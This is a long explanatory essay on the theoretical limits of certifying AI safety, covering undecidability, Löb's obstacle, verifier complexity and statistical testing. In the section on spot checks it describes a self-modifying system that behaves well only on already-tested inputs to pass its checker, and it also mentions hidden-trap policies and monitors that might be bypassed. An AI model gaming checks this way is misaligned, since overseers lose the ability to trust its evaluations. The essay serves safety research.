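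How much generality a system loses by having to halt depends on how people use it. Many valuable tasks have inputs of limited size and a natural end. But if operators restart an agent from its saved notes whenever its time runs out, the separate runs form a loop again, and the guarantee covers only one run at a time. Melo and colleagues also make clear that a halting system, whose safety is decidable, may still be provably unsafe.

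### One finite machine, or all of them

Gumbau Mezquita's reply begins with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. It concerns finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as a network of computers in which some pairs are connected. The statement "every computer is connected to another computer" is true in some networks and false in others, and anyone can check such a statement in one network by going through the computers. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure.

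His proof uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine, we can write a statement that describes a complete record of a run that halts, giving the tape's contents and the machine's position and state at each step. A finite structure that fits this description exists exactly when the machine halts, so the statement's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when the machine runs forever. A method that could confirm every statement true in all finite structures could therefore confirm every case of a machine running forever, which no method can do.

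Gumbau Mezquita treats each possible arrangement of hardware and surroundings as a finite structure. Whether a system is safe is decidable for any one arrangement, but not for all of them together. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that Melo and colleagues have solved only the local problem, because a system that modifies itself could end up in any arrangement.

A real machine is in one arrangement at a time, though, and the supply of matter limits how large it can grow. There are only finitely many arrangements of up to a trillion parts, so safety in all of them is decidable, even if nobody could ever check each one. More importantly, Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only to methods that must work for every statement. Some statements have short proofs that cover all sizes at once. For example, the cat detector's output lies between 0 and 1 in networks of every size, and the theorem doesn't prevent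 us from proving this.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from the two levels of difficulty that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A verifier is tractable if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. No single verifier, however slow, can be sound and complete for all finite arrangements. For a single arrangement, Gumbau Mezquita argues that any language rich enough to describe a self-improving agent can also express PSPACE-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe that no tractable method solves these, but nobody has proved it. Gumbau Mezquita also infers that any method would need exponential time, which goes slightly too far because the usual assumption doesn't rule out growth rates between tractable and exponential.

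The paper's example is chess, which has roughly 10<sup>44</sup> positions. A best move always exists, but no computer can find it by searching the whole game. Safety, however, may be more like playing only legal moves, which doesn't require solving chess. Verifiers that give up completeness, as eBPF's does, avoid the conflict. How much this limits them depends on how many useful systems they reject, which the theorem doesn't measure.

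### A rule that turns programs into other programs

The more original part of the paper deals with self-modification. Every program has a number, and Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a computable rule that takes any program's number and returns its successor's number. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a sequence of programs. The standard of safety stays the same throughout, because any program would meet a standard that changed along with the system.

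The main theorem has three assumptions:

- If two programs behave identically, so do their successors.
- The program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether modification leaves its safety status unchanged. Because successors depend only on behaviour, whether a program keeps its status also depends only on its behaviour. The silent program keeps its status and the safe program with the unsafe successor does not, so Rice's theorem applies.

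However, an unsafe program that stays unsafe also keeps its status. People usually want to know whether a program they already know is safe will remain safe. Gumbau Mezquita states that no algorithm can determine this either, but that claim does not follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the modification makes it answer only the input 0. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts the loss of safety is right about every safe program.

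A small change repairs the argument. Suppose that the silent program counts as safe, which is more natural if safety means never doing harm, and that it stays safe. We take a safe program with an unsafe successor and make it run an arbitrary silent computation first. If the computation never stops, the new program is silent and will stay safe. If the computation stops, the new program behaves like the old one, so it is safe now but its successor won't be. We know the new program is safe today in either case, but predicting whether it will still be safe after the change requires knowing whether the computation stops. So even with a perfect certificate for the present version, no algorithm can work out in every case whether the next version is safe.

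Gumbau Mezquita draws the stronger conclusion that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general. Both parts have counterexamples. Suppose the cat detector adds a new layer every night but always keeps its last step. Its behaviour may never settle, but a single proof shows that its output will always lie between 0 and 1. A universal Turing machine is general, because it can run any program it receives as input, yet its own rules never change. The danger then lies in the programs it receives, which brings back the problem of checking a fixed machine.

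The paper accepts that designers can escape the theorem by allowing only a small, fixed set of changes, though this rules out some self-improvement. They could also let the system make any change that comes with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita objects that nobody can recompute the certificate before the change, when the decision to allow it has to be made. But the rule for changing the system is computable, so the system can write out its successor's code and submit it for checking without running it. The paper is right that if the new version starts work before the check is finished, an unchecked system will be acting for a time. Developers can prevent this by waiting for the check, but waiting may be expensive, and a developer with impatient competitors may not do it.

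Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a chain of certificates, one for each version, can never guarantee that all future versions are safe. But it can if each certificate also covers the handover to the next version. If the present version is safe, and every safe version hands over only to another safe version, then all later versions are safe. The hard part is getting a system to prove that its handovers are safe.

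### Supervisors and spot checks

Developers might instead have a second AI watch the first. Several research programmes are built on this idea, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can decide between them. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor weaker than the system has blind spots, while one strong enough to have none is itself an AGI, whose future reliability nobody can certify. Adding more supervisors doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can certify the last one.

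The theorem assumes that every supervisor can carry out any computation and modifies itself. The paper gives a reason for the first assumption, but a supervisor doesn't need to modify itself to supervise, and one whose code never changes can't become unreliable by rewriting itself. The ability to carry out any computation is also much less than general intelligence, since ordinary programming languages have it.

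A supervisor can be far simpler than the system it checks if the system does the hard part. With proof-carrying code, the system supplies a proof, and the supervisor only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by a listed rule. A program that does this can be short enough for people to read in full. The filter proposed by Melo and colleagues can also be a simple supervisor.

These simple supervisors work only if someone can state precisely what to check. Debate and related methods are meant for cases where nobody can, such as judging whether a long piece of advice is honest. Gumbau Mezquita's regress is more worrying in those cases, because people would be relying on an AI's judgement with only its track record as evidence.

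The paper's last main theorem is about checkers that test a system on a finite number of inputs at each stage and pass it if every result is acceptable. In the simplest case, the checker tests the inputs from 0 to *t* on day *t*. A system could change itself daily so that it behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all larger ones. The checker would then pass the system every day, even though it would always violate the rule on inputs not yet tested.

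This argument is correct, but it covers only checkers that see just inputs and outputs. A checker that reads the code could find the list of exceptions, and a checker that requires a proof of safety would never receive a valid proof. The argument also assumes that the system has the test inputs in advance. If testers draw the inputs at random after the code is final, they will probably catch frequent failures, though perhaps not rare ones.

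Gumbau Mezquita dismisses checkers that reject some systems with a clean record, because they turn away safe systems. But such a checker may still be sound. The paper's conclusion is more modest than its opening, and accepts that whether a particular system ever gets past its checker is an empirical question.

### The Löbian obstacle

In a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty for systems that try to prove their successors safe. A property "tiles" if each version of an agent passes it on to the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only when they can prove that the action meets some standard.

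Proof is attractive for systems that modify themselves because errors need not build up. If the axioms are true, the billionth theorem is as reliable as the first. A test that has a small, independent chance of error each time it is run will very likely give a wrong result at least once over a billion modifications.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if a proof system, T, proves that the action is safe. The agent designs a cleverer successor that follows the same rule. It can't check everything the successor will do in advance, because if it could, it would have little need for a cleverer successor. So it has to reason more generally that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that everything the successor does will therefore be safe.

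The agent can confirm from the successor's code that the successor acts only on proofs in T. It must also show that whatever T proves is true, but T can't prove this, even though the agent already relies on T for its own actions. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", for some statement S, then T also proves S. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable only when it can already prove the statement itself. The agent could show that T is right about the successor's actions only by first proving each of those actions safe.

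Löb's proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Logicians can construct a sentence, L, that amounts to "if T proves L, then S is true". Now reason within T:

1. Suppose that T proves L. T can verify that it has done so, and L states that S is true in that case, so T also proves S.
2. By the starting assumption, S is then true.
3. This shows that if T proves L, then S is true. But that is just what L states, so T has now proved L.
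4. T can verify that it has proved L, and S follows.

These steps work for any S, including "1 = 0". A system that proved "if S is provable, then S is true" for every S would therefore prove every statement, even false ones.

The obstacle stops an agent that insists on proof from approving a successor that can prove as much as the agent can. Such an agent would have to either stop improving or accept something less than proof. The obstacle doesn't make the successor dangerous, because if T's theorems are true, the successor's actions are safe whether or not the agent can prove it.

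The simplest workaround is to give the agent a stronger system, consisting of T plus an axiom that T's theorems are true. The agent can then approve a successor that uses T. But the successor has only T, so it can approve only a successor that uses a weaker system, and so each generation can prove less than the one before.

Another idea is to let the agent act when T proves that a proof of safety exists, even if the agent doesn't have that proof. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) shows why this fails. The agent might prove that either the action is safe or T proves it safe, without proving which. That seems a good enough reason to act, but no rule covers it. Adding a rule for this case creates a larger system, to which Löb's theorem also applies.

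Agents that reason about beliefs can run into the same problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces it to three ordinary assumptions: an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes whatever its logic proves. When the logic allows self-referential sentences, these assumptions lead to Löb's theorem and make the standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent. The paper presents two alternative logics that avoid the problem.

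### What later work has solved

The original problem now has technical solutions, but *Vingean Reflection*, a report from a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the 2013 draft, calls them "by no means satisfactory". They handle the Löbian obstacle, where an agent can't improve because it trusts its successors too little, and its opposite, the procrastination paradox, where an agent trusts them so much that it may never do its job. In the paradox, an agent has to press a button at some point. Each day it reasons that it can leave the job to tomorrow's version, which will make sure that the button gets pressed, and so the button is never pressed.

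A later paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, implemented the step from "this has a proof" to "this is true" in working proof software, using an extra mathematical assumption. An outside reviewer quoted by MIRI noted that the paper contained no case study that used the implementation.

Another way to avoid the contradiction that Löb found is to use probabilities instead of proofs. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Given that it will later assign a statement a probability above 95%, the method will, roughly speaking, assign it at least 95% now, even if it would otherwise assign a low probability. It makes sensible exceptions for paradoxical statements such as "my future self will give this statement a probability below 50%". The method can therefore trust its future probabilities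 without contradiction, but this trust amounts to confidence rather than proof.

Trusting a successor also means trusting its choices. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves several results about agents that choose whatever they expect to have the best outcome. The simplest is about an agent that settles its whole plan in advance, in a world where outcomes depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. Such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because it could gain just as much by acting as the rewritten version would. Demski et al. find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has planned for every situation never has to trust a decision it can't foresee.

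Demski and colleagues' best theorem is about an agent that makes one decision at a time and knows the rule its later decisions will follow, but not what they will be. Under strong assumptions, the agent still has no reason to rewrite itself. Each modification can change its response to only one situation and cannot lead to further modifications. The agent must also be able to estimate how good a later decision will be before it knows what the decision is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have chosen it. They call their restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe" and present the proofs as sketches. They want to replace the unrealistic assumptions with something based on logical induction, but so far they have only conjectures about how to do it.

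Even a realistic theorem of this kind would leave gaps. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to change itself might still do so when it is indifferent, and people or accidents could change it. An agent with harmful goals would also have no reason to give them up. These theorems are about preserving good properties, which designers would first have to build in.

### Keeping the checker fixed

A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post by Abram Demski about this research, preferred to assume that one level of the learning algorithm never changes, while the AI beneath it becomes very powerful. If that fixed level is a proof checker, much of the difficulty disappears. No version of the AI has to prove its own proof system trustworthy, because people have already decided to trust the checker and each new version has to pass it. However, the AI can't improve the checker, and it must have no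 way to bypass it.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes software designed along these lines. It has a fixed set of safety conditions that every new release must preserve, and a machine-checked proof that its self-improvement loop can't bypass the controls. The proof is about a model of the software, so whether it holds for the running code also depends on how closely the model matches that code. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another system, SEVerA, which lets agents evolve but places formal requirements on their outputs and provides a verified fallback. These requirements and the fallback are similar to the filter and default answer that Melo and colleagues proposed.

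A fixed checker is less reliable if it learned its standards from examples. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots that improve themselves, reports that one saved verifier was wrong about 91% of the later attempts it passed. A learned judge may miss new kinds of failure, whereas a valid proof stays valid when the robot changes. The review therefore allows people to revise evaluators, as long as no changeable part of the system both proposes a change and judges it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests running the old and new evaluators on the same frozen set of candidates and comparing both with a reference that the AI can't alter. It still lists verifying systems that change their own evaluators as an open problem.

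Many self-improving systems don't use proofs to choose their changes. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues) describes coding agents that edit their own code and favour the versions that score higher on programming tests. It reports that a version's score doesn't reliably predict how good its descendants will be. Löb's theorem is no obstacle to these agents because they don't use proofs, but they also lose the protection against accumulating errors that made proof attractive. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves that, under some conditions, a safety check that sometimes makes mistakes can't keep the total risk bounded and also keep accepting improvements forever.

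## Claims that safe systems are too rare to find or too hard to check

If engineers build only finite systems, an algorithm could in principle decide whether each one is safe. Even then, safe systems might be so rare that training never produces one, or checking a system might take longer than anyone can wait. Jasper Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues for both barriers and for three more, which concern data, memory and the training process. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the result on checking but does not examine its proof. The objections to Yao below come from working through the proofs, not from a published critic.

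Yao begins with an "Enumeration Paradox". People use machine learning for tasks whose rules they can't fully list. Yao argues that making a learned system safe would require examples covering every rule, which people could produce only if they had the full list. The same reasoning would imply that a network can't learn to recognise cats, because nobody can list the rules for that either. Yet networks trained on a finite set of pictures recognise cats they have never seen. They also make mistakes, so the paradox is a reason not to expect perfection, but it doesn't limit how rare the mistakes can become.

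### Do safe systems have zero volume?

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. We can think of a network with a million weights as a point in a space with a million dimensions, and of the safe networks as a region of that space. Yao claims that this region has measure zero, which means that it has no volume, like a sheet with no thickness in a room. A randomly chosen network would then have zero probability of being safe.

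The proof is about networks of ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network's safety margin is the distance from the inputs it might receive to the nearest point where its behaviour becomes unsafe, and the network counts as safe if this margin is at least some required amount. The margin varies continuously with the weights, and some change in the weights reduces it. Yao concludes that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can make any safe network unsafe.

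That is true only of networks that have exactly the required margin. If the required margin is 1 and a network has a margin of 2, a small enough change to the network leaves its margin close to 2. All the networks near it are therefore safe too, and together they fill a positive volume. Suppose a network takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, outputs the ReLU of *wx* + *b*, and is unsafe if the output reaches 1. If *w* and *b* are both between 0 and 0.4, *x* would have to be at least 1.5 for the output to reach 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. These safe networks fill a square of area 0.16.

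The paper's simulation also contradicts the theorem. Yao drew 50,000 simple policies (rules for turning inputs into actions) at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) met the safety standard of a hazard probability below 1%. If safe policies had measure zero, the expected number would be zero. At the measured rate, finding one would take about 270 random draws.

Yao uses a separate theorem to extend results about perfect safety to systems with a small rate of error. One step wrongly assumes that every system that meets a loose standard also meets a stricter one, when only the reverse is true. Someone under six feet tall, for example, isn't necessarily under five feet. The paper mentions unfinished work on verifying its core theorems in Lean, a proof-checking program that would reject this step.

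Even if the safe region had no volume, training might still reach it. Yao argues that training follows a one-dimensional path, which will almost surely miss the region. But a path can easily hit something with no volume, as when a fly crossing a room meets a flat sheet. Yao therefore assumes that the region is thinner still, more like a thread than a sheet, and that training paths miss regions that thin. The conclusion follows, but the assumptions already contain nearly all of it. They also leave out that training has a direction. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the lowest point, which has no volume, because the slope leads there.

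Designers can also put a system in such a region on purpose. An engineer who disconnects a network from a valve sets the weight of that connection to exactly 0, which would almost never happen by chance. An upper bound on risk also doesn't require perfect safety. If risk varies continuously with the weights, as Yao assumes, any network close enough to a perfectly safe one has a risk below a ceiling such as one in a million.

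A related argument concludes that safe systems are hard to find because they are a tiny fraction of all possible systems. A system that reads four bits and answers yes or no has 65,536 possible behaviours. If only one of them is safe, the safe fraction is 1 in 65,536, and with ten bits it falls to about 1 in 10<sup>308</sup>. But a rare behaviour can be easy to program. Only one of the 65,536 behaviours correctly reports whether a four-bit number is even, and a beginner can write that program in one line. The safe fraction also depends on how many inputs can lead to harm. If only three of the sixteen can, and each has one safe answer, one behaviour in eight is safe.

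### Data, memory and the direction of training

The argument about data starts from the fact that a one-in-a-million disaster will probably not appear in a data set much smaller than a million cases, so a system can't rely on direct experience to learn about it. But people have avoided nuclear war without experiencing thousands of nuclear wars, because they can reason from descriptions, physics and smaller accidents.

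Yao adds a theorem that any system trained on finite data keeps at least some minimum risk. It assumes that perfectly safe systems have measure zero and that every other system has at least that minimum risk. If risk varies continuously, as the premise states, these assumptions can hold only where no perfectly safe system exists. Close neighbours of a perfectly safe system would have less than the minimum risk, so they would have to be perfectly safe too, and together they would fill a positive volume, contradicting the assumption of measure zero. The theorem therefore can't show that safe systems exist but can't be reached.

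The argument about memory is that safety depends on arbitrary rules, such as laws and taboos, and that there are too many of them for any feasible network to store. Yao gives no figure for the size of the rules or the capacity of a network, so the two can't be compared. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, because elsewhere it calls safety "a highly compressible concept". Its count of behaviours also uses the function that always outputs 0 as an example of a safe one, and that is about as simple as a function can be. A system can often be safe without knowing a rule, by looking it up, asking someone or declining to act.

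The last of the five barriers is that training for capability works against safety. Each training step changes the weights in the direction that most improves performance. Yao holds that this generally conflicts with the direction that most improves safety, because capability comes from smoothing over details while safety depends on sharp exceptions. This may happen in some cases, but the paper never calculates either direction. Its evidence is a table of observations, including that some more capable models made more errors and that attempts to get round models' safeguards succeeded more than 90% of the time in one study. These are real failures of particular models, but the table doesn't show that greater capability caused them.

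Some step improves both capability and safety unless the two directions are exactly opposite. For example, if one direction is north and the other is south-east, a step east-north-east makes some progress in both. Developers would have to give up some speed to take that step, and competition might discourage them, but that is a different argument from Yao's.

### Catastrophes that are not disasters

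A second paper extends the case to universal approximators, families of functions that can come as close as we like to any continuous function. Neural networks have this property if they can be large enough. Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Almost every smooth function is dense with singularities, points where its behaviour changes abruptly. The source for this is a theorem of the mathematician Hassler Whitney.
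2. A universal approximator can imitate such functions.
3. Real-world tasks require it to do so. The evidence is adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that cause a network to make large errors.
4. Every useful network is therefore dense with catastrophes.

In singularity theory, a catastrophe is a sudden change in behaviour as conditions change smoothly. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 20 degrees has one. Such a change can be harmless, so a proof that networks have many catastrophes would not raise our estimate of the risk of extinction.

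The first step also reverses what Whitney's theorem implies about singularities. Whitney showed in 1955 that a typical smooth map from one plane to another has only two kinds of singularity, folds along curves and cusps at isolated points. Curves and points have no area, so these singularities are sparse, not dense.

The second step is true, but a family of functions can include one that behaves a certain way without every member behaving that way. Polynomials are also universal approximators over a limited range of inputs, so the same reasoning would imply that the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which is a polynomial, is catastrophic.

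The third step has some evidence to support it. Adversarial examples are a serious weakness in any system that somebody might attack. But Yao infers from them that the tasks themselves are unstable. An adversarial image usually looks the same to a person as the original, and its correct answer hasn't changed. The task is therefore stable at that point, and the network has made an error.

The graph of a ReLU has a kink at 0, where its slope changes from 0 to 1. Yao counts inputs near a kink as catastrophic, and reports that about 43% of the input space is "catastrophically unstable" for a ReLU network with 100 units and two inputs. But the output doesn't jump at a kink. For example, a ReLU gives 0 for an input of −0.01 and 0.01 for an input of 0.01.

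Another formula in the paper limits a safe network's complexity, which is roughly its number of weights, to about 0.000028. By this formula, a network with a single weight, which just multiplies its input by a constant and has no kinks, would be about 35,000 times too complex to be safe. The formula also implies that requiring catastrophic inputs to be closer to a kink increases their number. It should reduce their number, as the formula behind the 43% correctly implies. Yao relies on the faulty formula for the "Impossibility Sandwich", the claim that every useful network is far more complex than any safe one.

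The paper also cites the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a network's outputs are to changes in its weights. In large networks, some weight changes affect the outputs millions of times more than others. That can make training difficult, but it doesn't show that a small change in the input will have a large effect, because the weights normally stay fixed once a network is in use.

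Yao argues that networks can work despite these instabilities because ordinary inputs seldom trigger them, many tasks tolerate some error, and training tends to produce stable behaviour near the training data. This is a reasonable account of how a network can be both useful and brittle. But if most of these "catastrophes" are errors that people can tolerate, we can't infer much about the chance of a disaster from their number.

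### How hard is it to check a network?

Complexity theory classifies decidable problems by how much time or memory they need as the input grows. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether any input makes a given network do harm, because a harmful input is the proof. coNP contains the problems where every "no" has such a proof, including whether a network is safe on all inputs.

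A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP in the same sense, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. A tractable method for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP and coNP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but the question, known as the P versus NP problem, is unsolved.

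The proof that checking safety is coNP-complete is correct, and it is the most solid result in the two papers. Yao takes any logical formula with true-or-false variables and constructs a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The policy is safe on every input if and only if the formula is always true, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem. Some policies are therefore hard to check because they encode hard logic problems.

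The same paper says that this also holds for systems that make occasional errors. But the proof covers only error rates below 2<sup>−*m*</sup>, and since there are 2<sup>*m*</sup> inputs, a system with a single bad input already has an error rate of 2<sup>−*m*</sup>. Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion, and claims that this falls in the hard range for any sufficiently complex system. In fact, it falls outside that range for any system with 30 or more variables, because one in a billion is then above 2<sup>−*m*</sup>. With 29 or fewer variables, there are at most about 540 million inputs, and a computer can try them all.

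Yao also describes a policy with a hidden trap that depends on a secret key, and argues that nobody could check the policy without breaking the encryption. But the trap goes off on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss it only about one time in a million. A trap triggered only by one particular password would be far harder to find. Großmann reports a more convincing result of this kind from Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

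According to another theorem, for any list of alignment techniques, there is a policy on which they all fail. A technique that replaces every policy with one that does nothing is a counterexample, although it has no practical use.

Großmann collects other researchers' results on the kinds of network that people use. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input along, or off, outputting zero. Once a checker fixes which units are on, the network does only linear arithmetic, which is easy to analyse. But *N* units have up to 2<sup>*N*</sup> on-off patterns, and in the worst case every known method has to search a huge number of them.

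Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in 2026 that checking simple properties of transformers, the design behind most language models, can be EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Their result is about a simplified transformer in which each attention unit takes information from a single position in the text, whereas standard language models blend information from many positions. Großmann also lists checking rules about behaviour over time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". This is PSPACE-complete when the rules are written in a standard logical language, but engineers have used such checks on hardware and software for decades.

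Großmann describes these as "general worst-case results" that limit the prospect of a general procedure for certifying AI in open-ended use, and accepts that they don't make every restricted system or property hard to check. This reading is fair, but it is much weaker than the paper's title, which denies that alignment is solvable. Großmann also makes two claims that don't depend on complexity theory. The first is that people's values conflict and change, so there is no fixed target to check against. The second is that individually aligned systems can do harm together. If so, a proof about one system doesn't bound the risk from many interacting systems.

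Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable system with bad aims would search for the rare situations where its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to demand safety on every input, but the coNP-completeness result applies to checkers that must handle every *system*. As with the halting problem, a gatekeeper can avoid having to judge every system by rejecting any design that comes without a proof of safety.

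Complexity theory gives another reason why such a gatekeeper would turn away some safe systems. Every unsafe system has a short proof that it is unsafe, but unless NP = coNP, some safe systems have no short proof of their safety.

### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Yao warns that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. Completeness results compare problems with each other but don't give running times, so they don't imply this on their own. To draw conclusions about running times, researchers relied on a further assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. After more than 50 years of work, the best algorithms for NP-complete problems had barely improved on trying every possibility, and in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, Beame (2024) called exponential time "a reasonable stronger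 conjecture" than the belief that no tractable algorithm exists.

The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. According to the hypothesis, there is a fixed number *c* above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case.

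AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and a Lean version of the proof exists. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2<sup>*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)</sup> steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

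The completeness results still stand, and P versus NP is still open. But the usual reason for expecting NP-complete problems to take exponential time is gone, and it is gone for coNP-complete problems too, because the new algorithms also give the right answer when a formula has no solution. Results that relied on the hypothesis now need another proof, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true. The transformer result never relied on the hypothesis, because EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have no tractable algorithm, whatever the answer to P versus NP.

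A faster 3-SAT algorithm would not necessarily make AI systems faster to check. Computer scientists can translate any problem in NP into 3-SAT, but the translation adds variables. The standard method gives each logic gate in a circuit its own variable, so a circuit with 100 input bits and 10,000 gates becomes a formula with about 10,100 variables. Trying every input takes 2<sup>100</sup> runs of the circuit. To beat that, a 3-SAT algorithm would need a running time below about 2<sup>n/100</sup>, where n is the number of variables in the formula.

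The same thing happens elsewhere in NP. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The best algorithms for it still take about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, and the new algorithm doesn't help because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Solving every problem in NP in subexponential time this way would require a far faster algorithm for 3-SAT.

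The refutation changes almost nothing on real computers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that the algorithm will never beat the method used in practical solvers, which uses each dead end to rule out similar ones.

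Those solvers often handle large formulas quickly, though they fail on some. Many random 3-SAT formulas are even easier. A random formula with few clauses relative to its number of variables almost certainly has a solution, and one with many almost certainly has none, so counting the clauses is enough to predict the answer. The hard cases lie near the boundary between the two. A trained network isn't a random formula, so we can't infer from these results how hard a network is to check, and we can't infer it from the worst case either.

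Fortnow also notes that an efficient algorithm for NP-complete problems would let us find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long. No one has found such an algorithm, but AI models have begun to prove major theorems without one. They could also look for proofs that particular AI systems are safe, if someone can define "safe" precisely enough.

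## What failure-free operation can show about rare disasters

Without a proof that a system is safe, developers can run it many times and count the failures. This works well when failures are common. For catastrophes, the count so far is zero, which we would expect from a perfectly safe system but also from one that will fail on its billionth use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability of failure, *p*, on each use, and one use doesn't affect another. It gets through a single use with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* uses with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of 2,995 uses without a failure is just under 5%. A tester who sees 2,995 uses and no failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, because a system with that rate or a higher one would have failed during the test at least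 95% of the time.

For small values of *p*, the number of failure-free uses needed for 95% confidence is close to 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A bound of one in a billion takes about 3 billion such uses. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number only to about 4.6/*p*, but lowering the bound tenfold requires ten times as many uses.

Even if the chance of a disaster per use is shown to be very low, there could still be many disasters a year. A chatbot with a billion weekly users who each send it ten requests a week handles 520 billion requests a year. If its developers have shown only that the chance of a disaster is below one in a billion per request, they haven't ruled out 520 disasters a year. To show that the chance is below 1% per year, which would still add up over decades, they would have to show that it is below about one in 52 trillion per request. That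 takes 156 trillion requests without a disaster, or 300 years of use.

The 300-year figure doesn't depend on the number of users. A chatbot with ten times as many users would produce evidence ten times as fast, but would also have ten times as many chances to cause a disaster. After one year without a disaster, we could say with 95% confidence only that the probability of a disaster in the next year is below 95%.

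### A million years of testing

Engineers faced this limit long before chatbots. A common requirement for each critical system on a passenger aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

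In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test for such a requirement. Their example in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Testing a single copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years. With 100 copies it would take about 11,400 years, and with 10,000 copies about 114 years.

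Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem, because testers tend to find the frequent bugs first. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for flight, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

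Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing also cannot establish independence at the level required. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure. A developer who relies on several AI monitors to catch one another's mistakes has the same difficulty.

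Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that people use rarely and testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. An AI system that people consulted only on a few major decisions might qualify, if anyone could write realistic tests of those decisions and tell which answers were right.

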